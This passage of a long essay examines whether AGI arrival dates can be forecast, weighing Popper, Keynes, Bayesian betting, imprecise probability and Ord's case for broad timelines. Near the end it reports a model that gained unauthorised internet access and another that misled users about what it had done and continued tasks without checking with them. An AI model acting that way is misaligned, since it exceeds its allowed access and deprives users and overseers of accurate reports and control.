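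AI forecasters have no better record on AI progress than people do. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Staff of the institute told him that instructing a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't help, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. If AI forecasters have learned from human forecasters to use reference classes in which progress is slow, asking a thousand of them will give a very precise estimate with the same error.

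### Questions nobody can score in time

Forecasters who predict an AGI date decades away may be retired or dead before anyone can score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses how to run forecasting tournaments when feedback comes this slowly. One method is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If one group's median for AGI by 2050 is 40%, a participant in another group who predicted 35% scores better than one who predicted 70%. Participants can't see the other group's answers, so their best strategy should be to work out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence. In an earlier experiment on questions with known answers, Karger and others found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

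Scoring participants on how well they predict another group's answers can't correct a mistake that both groups share. A participant who thinks AGI will come in 2032 but expects the other group to say 2055 will probably score better by answering 2055. In the Persuasion Tournament, people who were good at predicting others' answers also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. That might mean the lower estimates were better, or only that these people understood the conventional view, which among superforecasters was badly wrong about AI benchmarks.

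Questions about what people will say can also mislead readers. LEAP asked its experts how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the results as including a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the description after the critic titotal and others objected, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting people's later opinions is different from predicting AI progress. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero.

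Another approach is to find intermediate indicators, near-term events whose outcomes should change people's long-range forecasts. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, and thinks there is a 25% chance that by 2028 an AI will run a small company profitably for a year without help. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 70%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 30% if it doesn't, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. Writing down both revisions now makes it harder for her to explain the result away in 2028.

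The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. If both sides expect much the same events before 2030, even perfect scoring of their forecasts until then will do little to show which side is right about 2100.

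## Arguments that no date can be justified

Some critics think nobody can justify a date, or even a probability, for an event like AGI. Clearer definitions, better data and more practice might fix some of forecasters' problems, but these critics think the effort would be wasted. If they are right, "AGI in 2060" and "AGI will never arrive" are as unjustified as "AGI in 2030".

### Popper on predicting discoveries

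The philosopher Karl Popper spent years attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell the future. His main targets were Marxists who thought that communism was inevitable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted historicism by logic alone. His argument, which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, has this core:

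1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise probably applies to AGI, because even most people who expect it soon think that human or artificial researchers will have some new ideas first. The second is more doubtful. Popper found it convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that if someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

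Popper also published a formal proof in 1982 and credited its technique to Alan Turing. The proof concerns any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor can't predict a result until it has done the work, and by then the result is no longer in the future. Popper thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists.

But we can sometimes know when a result will arrive without knowing what it will be. Suppose a computer is looking for a factor of a twelve-digit number by trying every possible divisor, starting with the smallest. If the number has any factors besides 1 and itself, the smallest of them is below a million. So we know in advance that a computer trying a thousand divisors a second will finish within 17 minutes, even though we don't know what it will find.

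The computer example shows that Popper's conclusion that we can't predict the content of future discoveries doesn't automatically extend to their timing. It doesn't show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, because the computer is using a method that is certain to work and AGI researchers may not have one.

Popper claimed less than some of his followers do. He accepted that economists could test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions, and ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the outcome. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2021) discussed where the critique goes too far and how researchers studying the long-run future could make claims that evidence might refute.

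### Estimating when an unknown idea will come

People have often foreseen an invention without knowing how to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* uses the example of television to criticise Popper's second premise. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton suggested in a letter to *Nature* that cathode-ray tubes could both capture and display moving pictures, although nobody yet had a device that could capture them this way. The BBC began regular broadcasts with such equipment 28 years later. Swinton had foreseen roughly what television would be, but he had no good way to tell whether it would take ten years or sixty.

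Scientists can sometimes estimate the timing as well. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders planned to read the human genetic sequence within 15 years. They didn't know what the sequence was, but they finished in 2003, apart from about 8% that was too repetitive for the methods of the time. They already had a slow way of reading DNA and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. By contrast, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades, but no power station runs on fusion today.

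Whether we can estimate the date of AGI depends partly on how many discoveries it still needs. This is true even when nobody can foresee what any of those discoveries will be. Suppose AGI needs one big idea, which has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and takes 20 years on average. The 80% range for its arrival is about 2 to 46 years. Now suppose AGI needs 25 small ideas, one after another, which take 20 years on average in total. Short and long waits mostly cancel out, so the 80% range shrinks to about 15 to 25 years.

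This is probably why the costs of many technologies have fallen fairly regularly, even though engineers could not have described the next year's improvements in advance. It helps people who think AGI will come from thousands of small improvements to current methods, but does little for those who think a deep insight is missing, and who should give a very wide range. Even forecasters who hold the first view have to estimate how many improvements AGI needs. If the number could be anything from 10 to 60, the average wait could be anything from 8 to 48 years.

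### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, who develops Popper's ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), draws a stronger conclusion. He distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which claim to know what nobody can yet know. In a passage quoted in Noah's notes, he says that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. If so, even a careful estimate of a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 is a prophecy, just as a confident date would be.

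One argument is that people can't assign probabilities to possibilities they haven't thought of. People in 1900 had no estimate of how likely the internet was, because they had never conceived of it. By contrast, people have been thinking about AGI for decades, but an idea that nobody has had yet could still make it arrive much sooner than expected, or reveal an obstacle that delays it.

Deutsch's claim about probabilities conflicts with the evidence on technology costs, which fall largely because people learn how to make things better. Farmer and Lafond's simple model did not account for what engineers would learn, yet it predicted the size of its own errors well once they allowed for persistent shocks. Deutsch could reply that the model extends a trend without explaining it, so nobody would know in advance when it was about to fail. That is a good reason for caution, but a method can give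 calibrated probabilities for many technologies even if it can't identify the exceptions in advance.

Deutsch's argument applies equally to people who are sure that AGI is far away. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said it was extremely unlikely that new discoveries would ever replace the known fundamental laws of physics. Quantum mechanics and relativity soon followed. Someone who says that no idea in the next 15 years could lead to AGI makes the same kind of claim.

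### Laws, trends and growing children

Masrani uses Popper's distinction between laws and trends to argue that climate scientists can make long-range forecasts but AGI forecasters can't. The laws of physics will still hold in 2100, but a trend such as the growth of computing power can stop at any time. He was replying to Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that predicting AI was harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem.

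Daniel is right that climate scientists can't predict the temperature in 2100 from physical laws alone, because it also depends on future emissions, which will be affected by new knowledge, such as how to make a much cheaper battery. But they can use tested physics to calculate the warming from a given level of emissions. AGI forecasters have no comparable way to calculate how much general ability a given amount of compute will produce.

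Masrani warns against extending trends with the example of a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two. Extending that trend would predict a height of fifty feet at age fifty. But doctors forecast children's heights quite well, because they have measured many other children and know when growth usually stops. Trends in AI are more like the growth of the first child anyone has seen. We know that they will eventually stop, but not whether they will stop before AGI.

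### Knight and Keynes on incalculable chances

Some economists object to assigning probabilities to certain events, whether or not new knowledge is involved. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where there is a sound basis for a probability, from uncertainty, where there is none. A champagne maker who knows that a certain share of bottles burst every year can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no set of nearly identical decisions to count, and can only use judgement. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

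In a 1937 article, John Maynard Keynes gave as examples of uncertainty the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of such things, and that "We simply do not know." Applied to AGI, his argument is that a justified probability needs either a known mechanism, like that of a roulette wheel, or a record of similar cases, and that no probability of AGI's arrival is justified because AGI has neither.

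Some of Keynes's own examples are less hopeless than others. An analyst today can look at how much the price of copper has changed over many past twenty-year periods and give a rough range for the next one. The range would be wide, and it would assume that the copper market keeps behaving much as it has, but it would be better than nothing. The difference between risk and uncertainty is therefore one of degree, and forecasters can sometimes turn uncertainty into risk by collecting data. The arrival of AGI is much more uncertain in this sense than the price of copper, because there are no past arrivals to collect data on.

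Knight also admitted that a businessman usually estimates the chance that his own judgement is correct. So even he thought that people form something like probabilities when they lack a sound basis for them. But he denied that these estimates were as well founded as the champagne maker's figures.

### What a bet can reveal

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, argued that a probability doesn't need a mechanism or a record, because it measures how strongly a person believes something. We can find it by seeing which bets the person would accept. If £40 is the most you would pay for a ticket worth £100 if AGI arrives by 2035, and also the least you would sell it for, your probability is 40%. (Real bets on AGI are less clean, because £100 might be worth very little to you afterwards.)

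They also showed that such probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone would pay £40 for a ticket worth £100 if AGI arrives by 2035, and £70 for a ticket worth £100 if it does not. A bookmaker could sell her both for £110, and she would get back £100 whatever happened. She can avoid this loss only if her probabilities for the two outcomes add up to no more than 100%. If they add up to less, the bookmaker can profit by buying both tickets from her instead.

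Modern Bayesians build on this work. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Deutsch, Joe Walker describes Bayesianism as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. Bayesians can answer the claim that a probability for a unique event is meaningless, but not Keynes's complaint that there may be no good basis for choosing the number. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 1% chance and someone who gives it 99% can both avoid bets that would guarantee a loss.

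People also make choices that no single probability can explain. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely, since yellow counts in both bets. They prefer bets whose chances they know. A strict Bayesian calls this a mistake, but Knight's defenders think it is a reasonable response to not knowing the chances.

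### Using a range of probabilities

Some theorists of imprecise probability would let a person give a range instead of a single number. In the statistician Peter Walley's version, the lower end is the highest price at which you would buy a bet, and the upper end is the lowest price at which you would sell it. If your range for AGI by 2035 is 5% to 60%, you would pay up to £5 for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by then, sell it for £60 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

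Such a range can settle some decisions but not others. Suppose a health service could spend £1 million on an emergency plan that would save £100 million if AGI arrived by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 1%, which is true throughout the range. The service could also spend £30 million redesigning its medical training around AI, which would save another £100 million in the same circumstances. The redesign is worth its cost only if the chance is above 30%. It would lose £25 million on average at 5% and gain £30 million at 60%, so the range doesn't settle whether to do it.

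The health service now needs a rule for open cases such as the redesign. If it judges each option by its worst average result within the range, it will reject the redesign. If it uses the middle of the range, 32.5%, it will approve the redesign with an expected gain of £2.5 million, but it will again be relying on a single number. The ends of the range also need justifying. If the lower end were 0.5% instead of 5%, the emergency plan would no longer be a clear choice.

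New evidence can even widen the range. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2035 is put at 5% to 60%, and a new result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The range becomes 9.5% to 75%, so its width grows from 55 percentage points to about 65. Much stronger evidence would narrow it. A result 100 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then would give a range of 84% to 99%.

Ranges are a more honest way to express how little we know, but they still require judgement. A range of 0% to 100% would be the most modest, but it wouldn't settle either decision.

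### Narayanan and Kapoor on unsupported numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too poorly supported for governments to use. They say a forecaster could support such an estimate in three ways: by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a reliable theory, or by a proven record of good judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject.

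Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about extinction, and the parts of their argument apply to AGI dates to different extents. Induction works a little better for dates than for extinction. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction or reach human level, but many people have tried to build ambitious technologies, and forecasters can measure how long those attempts took. The resulting estimates are still very imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past data it uses. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18% across inputs he found plausible.

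Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to deduction applies almost completely to AGI timelines. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts, where scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Some forecasters assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly consider a far weaker assumption than those in the asteroid calculation.

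Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on forecasters' track records is much weaker for AGI dates than for tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. On a mixture of common and rare events, the better forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Track records therefore can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. But AGI by 2035 is not a tiny risk on most forecasts. If events of some kind really happen 30% of the time, a forecaster who says 30% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 15% after about 100 independent events.

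Nobody can forecast 100 independent arrivals of AGI, but forecasters could be tested on 100 AI milestones instead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success on milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on further ones, but they doubt that the milestones mean much. When they wrote, over 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in three subjects. But they didn't think governments could learn much about AI's effects from machines passing such exams.

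A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about unprecedented events when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They argue in their defence that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Many people accept that principle, but it concerns who has to justify a policy and gives no reason to think that AGI is further away. It also leaves companies and individuals free to use forecasts that would not justify a law, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

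### Landau-Taylor on the history of technology

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI timelines* argues from history rather than philosophy. He summarised it as saying that the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this." In other words, people have not been able to predict when new technologies would arrive, so they can't predict when AGI, which is also a new technology, will arrive. According to a reader who mostly agreed with him, Landau-Taylor thinks the arguments for late dates are just as sketchy as those for early ones.

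One of his examples is spaceflight, where early thinkers worked out some designs that later flew and others that nobody has built. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could in principle reach orbit. He could calculate how much fuel a rocket would need, but not that the first satellite would fly in 1957. Similarly, a good argument that AGI is possible is not evidence about whether it will take five years or a hundred.

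But some target dates in spaceflight have been met. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. That same year the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed a crewed landing on Mars in 1982, which never happened because the government would not pay for it. In a published reply to Landau-Taylor, a commenter similarly argues that progress in spaceflight slowed because there was little money to be made from it, and expects AGI to be different.

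History supports a weaker conclusion than Landau-Taylor's. In the study by Fye and colleagues, only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead got the timing roughly right, so a narrow date deserves little trust. But past forecasts also show how large the errors usually were, so forecasters can widen their next forecast to match. If past cases are similar enough to AGI to show that AGI forecasts are bound to fail, they are also similar enough to help us make better ones. A published reply likewise says Landau-Taylor makes a solid case against certainty about dates, but not against trying to estimate them.

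In the most hostile reply, a commenter calls the essay "extremely wrong" and insists that AGI can't be far away, because systems such as GPT-4 could already improve themselves. Landau-Taylor had warned about this mistake. An AI that can improve itself may still need many years to reach human level, and the commenter doesn't estimate how many.

Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's description of young sciences in which researchers don't yet agree on which questions to ask or what counts as evidence. If AI forecasting is in that state, more data may not lead forecasters to agree, because they will disagree about what the data mean. This is a good reason not to expect agreement soon, but a forecaster can still say which results would change her own mind.

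### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies came to treat as a target. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 might likewise attract money and bring AGI closer, or frighten governments into delaying it.

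In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can often be accurate even if publishing it changes the outcome, because the forecaster can allow for that change. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 would be 20% if everyone expected a zero chance, and rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points in the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 20% would raise the chance to 26%, so the forecast would be too low. A forecast of 28.6% would be accurate, because publishing it would raise the chance to 28.6%.

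Their result depends on people's reactions changing gradually as the published forecast changes. Suppose that governments would ban the most advanced AI research if the published chance of AGI by a given date reached 30%, and that the ban would cut the real chance from 40% to 10%. Any forecast below 30% is then too low and any forecast of 30% or more is too high, so no single public number can be correct. The forecaster can still publish two numbers, 40% without a ban and 10% with one.

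### Is refusing to forecast a forecast?

Defenders of AGI timelines often say that nobody can avoid forecasting. People have to act, and each action makes sense only if the chance of AGI is high enough or low enough, so anyone who acts is relying on a forecast. By this reasoning, a government that ignores AGI is in effect forecasting that it won't come soon.

Some choices do imply a view about when AGI will arrive. For example, a bank with failing accounting software might be able to replace it now for £40 million, or repair it for £10 million and replace it in 2032. The later replacement would cost £45 million, or almost nothing if AGI had arrived by the end of 2031 and could write the software. Repairing costs less on average if the chance of AGI by then is above one in three. If the managers replace the software now, they are acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if they refuse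 to discuss AGI.

Even here, their choice shows only that they are acting as if the chance is below a third, which could mean 30% or 0.01%. They may also have chosen the replacement for another reason, such as a regulator's demand, or may never have considered AI at all.

Other choices don't depend on the date. A hospital that fixes a serious security flaw in its patient records will benefit whether AGI arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never, so its managers can do the work without any opinion about AGI. They can also put off a decision that depends on AGI if waiting does no harm. The reader who mostly agreed with Landau-Taylor wrote, "There is no default!", and in cases like these a person who says "I don't know" is abstaining, not forecasting a late date.

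Treating "I don't know" as a probability of 50% leads to a contradiction. Someone who knew nothing about AGI would have to give 50% to its arrival by 2035, 50% to its arrival between 2036 and 2060, and 50% to its arriving later or never, which adds up to 150%.

The argument that nobody can abstain from forecasting also doesn't justify any particular date. A driver at an unmarked fork in the road has to turn left or right, but having to choose gives her no evidence about which road is correct. Keynes similarly thought that the need to act forces people in business to behave as if they had calculated the probabilities, although they haven't.

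### Which claims survive

The objections do much more damage to some kinds of claim than to others. The table gives a judgement for five examples.

| Claim | Popper and Deutsch: nobody can foresee discoveries | Knight and Keynes: no basis for a probability | Narayanan and Kapoor: too little support for policy | Landau-Taylor: nobody can time technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow date: "80% between 2030 and 2032" | Fails unless the remaining steps are known | Fails | Fails | Fails |
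| Broad distribution: "10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 75% by 2100" | Survives Popper's argument but not Deutsch's | Survives as an opinion, not as a measurement | Survives for private plans, not for restricting freedom | Survives if it is as wide as past errors suggest |
| Earliest date: "Not before 2040" | Fails, because an unexpected idea could come sooner | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum probability: "At least 5% by 2035" | Survives Popper's argument but not Deutsch's | Survives as the lower end of a range | Survives for private plans, not for restricting freedom | Survives |
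| Conditional: "AGI will probably come later if compute stops growing" | Survives, since Popper allowed conditional predictions | Survives if there is good evidence for the link | Survives if there is good evidence for the link | Survives, since it gives no date |

The claim that AGI will not arrive before 2040 is one of the hardest to defend, even though it sounds cautious, because it implies that no discovery in the next 13 years will be enough, including discoveries nobody has thought of. Doubting the arguments for an early date does not justify it. Someone who has only those doubts would do better to say that AGI before 2040 is unlikely and give a probability. An earliest date is easier to defend when it is very close, because developers need months to train and test a large model, though outsiders can't be sure what a company has already built in secret.

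Conditional claims are the most robust, but they can be uninformative. For example, almost everyone agrees that AGI will probably come later if developers stop increasing compute. A government considering a limit on compute would also want to know whether the delay would be two years or twenty. To answer that, a forecaster needs to know how far better algorithms could make up for the missing compute.

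## Stating a forecast and acting on it

A forecaster can accept most of these objections and still publish a useful forecast, as long as readers can later tell how accurate it was. Many forecasts don't allow this. In a paper with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, RAND (2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It found that AGI might plausibly arrive "between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier". The definition is reasonable, but the paper gives no probability for the window. An arrival in 2028 would count as "potentially earlier", and even if AGI arrived in 2045, the paper's defenders could say that the window had been plausible in 2025.

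### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

An accountable forecast needs a definition, a probability distribution, the conditions it depends on, its main assumptions, some predictions that can be checked sooner, and a statement of what would change it. The table shows "AGI by 2030" rewritten in this form, using invented numbers and the test of desk work described earlier.

| Part | Forecast made at the start of 2027 |
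|---|---|
| Definition | A single AI system completes at least 90% of 500 randomly drawn desk-work tasks at least as well as the median professional. Three professionals judge each task without knowing who did it. |
| Distribution | 20% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 77% by the end of 2035 and 93% by the end of 2050 |
| Conditions | There is a 25% chance of a slowdown, which means that all the leading developers stop training more capable models for at least six months in total, before AGI arrives and before the end of 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one. |
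| Main assumptions | Task horizons keep doubling about every 131 days and reach a working year in 2028. AI then needs about two more years to get from tidy test tasks to ordinary office work. |
| Intermediate predictions | 80% chance that METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 200 hours by the end of 2027; 60% chance that an AI system completes half of the 500 tasks by then |
| What would change it | If the 200-hour prediction fails, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 30%. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 55%. |

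The forecaster deliberately made the 200-hour prediction easy to meet. The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, the slowest of METR's rates, it would pass 200 hours in early December 2027. If it doesn't reach 200 hours in time, progress has probably slowed, and the forecaster has already said how far she would then lower her estimate. A forecaster who published only "AGI by 2030" would not have to admit an error until the end of 2030.

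Readers could also find out which part of the forecast was wrong. Suppose the horizon reaches a working year in 2028, but AI still can't do half of the 500 tasks by the end of 2030. The forecaster would have been right about the trend and wrong about how quickly success on tests leads to success at office work.

Readers can easily miss these details if they don't appear next to the date. *AI 2027* explained the distinction between mode and median only in a footnote, and several newspapers later confused the two.

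### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution. In early 2025 Dario Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median for the automation of remote work is 2045. Anyone who adopts a narrow range must think that equally capable people with other ranges are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Ord thinks this is overconfident, since in a disagreement between equals the other person is right half the time. These experts also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

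Suppose three equally credible forecasters give 80% intervals of 2028–2032, 2034–2042 and 2050–2070. If we can't tell which of them is right and average their distributions, the combined 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2064, which is much wider than any of the three, even though each forecaster is fairly confident.

Ord adds that most of the experts have broad distributions themselves. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 when Ord wrote. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% falling in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only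 for the most likely term would be ignoring a 65% chance that such AI arrives in a different one.

Ord imagines a policymaker who hears all this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come. Ord admits that this summary undersells the forecast, but thinks it is better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. His own distribution for transformative AI is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

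The argument from disagreement is a good one for people who can't judge the evidence themselves, but it has limits. Experts who define AGI differently may disagree less than their dates suggest, so averaging the dates can make the distribution too broad. Averaging also gives a careless forecaster as much weight as a careful one, unless we can tell them apart. Someone who has found a serious mistake in a forecast has good reason to give it less weight.

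### What a broad distribution rules out

Critics might object that someone who gives an interval of 3 to 100 years can hardly be wrong. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090, Ord can say that he took that date seriously. A forecaster could use a broad distribution to avoid ever responding to evidence.

Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and 20% within five, so he disagrees strongly with anyone who is almost certain it will arrive by 2030. His median is only 12 years away, so he also disagrees with anyone who thinks it almost impossible this century.

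His distribution will also score badly if a narrower one turns out to be right. Compare it with the distribution of a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to the years 2029 to 2031, to which Ord gives roughly 10%. If the event happens in those years, the narrow forecaster will have given it about eight times the probability that Ord did. If it doesn't, Ord will have given that outcome about 4.5 times the probability that the narrow forecaster did. (This assumes that both are forecasting the same event.)

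The critics are right that a broad distribution is harder to test soon. Ord gives an 80% probability that nothing transformative will happen in the next five years, so if nothing does, we will learn little about whether he was right. Forecasters with broad distributions therefore need intermediate predictions even more than those with narrow ones. For example, two people could both have a median of 2038, one because she thinks AI will soon stop improving at long tasks and the other because he thinks businesses will be slow to use it. They should make very different predictions about METR's results in 2028.

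### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives by attracting investment or prompting restrictions, just as Moore's law shaped the progress of chips. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its shared plans. A company that made equipment for chip factories could prepare for chips five years away because its customers were working to the same schedule. Economic forecasts can also change the outcome, but forecasting a hurricane doesn't change its path.

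In 2026 expectations of rapid progress led many people in the industry to ask for ways of slowing it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September.

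Some of the delays that followed had more immediate causes. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one gained unauthorised internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without checking with them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

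Anthropic's delay is a clearer case of expectations changing the schedule. On 30 November the company postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei meant this as a first step towards slowing a process in which AI systems build their own successors.

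These measures have probably had only a small effect on the date of AGI so far. OpenAI's pause lasted less than a month, and the company hopes to reuse the cancelled model's base model. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay, though it may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year, the 14-day waits would add up to eight weeks, but it would lose less progress than that because its researchers could keep using the previous model. A few weeks make little difference to a forecast that spans decades, but they could matter to someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

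The larger effect is on what a date means. A forecaster who says "2030" may be assuming that companies will develop AI as fast as they can, or may already have allowed for pauses and new laws. Readers need to know which, and how long a pause must last to count. Anthropic's delay would not count as a slowdown in the table above, where all the leading developers must stop for six months. Readers also need to know whether the forecast is about capability or public release. OpenAI delayed what the public could use when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but its researchers had already built the model, so the cancellation would not have affected a forecast about capability.

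Giving one probability with a slowdown and another without also makes scoring fairer. Suppose a forecaster warns that AGI is likely by 2030, governments respond by restricting AI research, and AGI doesn't arrive. Evaluators can score her probability for a world with restrictions as usual, but they can't check her probability for a world without them, since that world didn't happen.

### Choosing between a short project and a long one

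Suppose a charity has to choose between two projects that cost the same. The first takes a year and is worth 1. The second takes five years and is worth 3, but only if it ends before AGI arrives. The director's median forecast for AGI is four years from now. If she plans as if AGI will arrive exactly then, the second project is worth nothing and she will choose the first.

But if her distribution is about as broad as Kokotajlo's, she should think there is roughly a 45% chance that AGI will take more than five years. The second project is then worth 0.45 × 3, or 1.35 on average, and she should choose it. The choice depends on the width of her distribution as well as its median. If she had the same median but was 80% confident that AGI would take between three and five years, she might think there was only a 10% chance of it taking longer, and the second project would be worth 0.3 on average.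 The two projects are equally good when the chance that AGI will take more than five years is one in three.

Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

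Other considerations can reverse the result. Ord accepts that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people are doing it, than it will be later. If that doubled the value of the charity's one-year project, that project would be the better choice. The example also assumes that the charity can do only one project. If it could find a new one-year project each year, each worth 1, five of them would be worth more than the five-year project even if AGI never came. Ord guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

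A group can also divide the work, with some people preparing for an early date and others for a late one. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may prepare too little for late arrival, neglecting projects that take five years or more.

### Forecasts as scenarios

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way, as descriptions of possible futures that governments should plan for. They particularly want planners to consider plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation.

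Some proposals try to avoid dates altogether. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a January meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, meaning those worth taking however AI develops. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on any path to AGI, while keeping its long-term options open.

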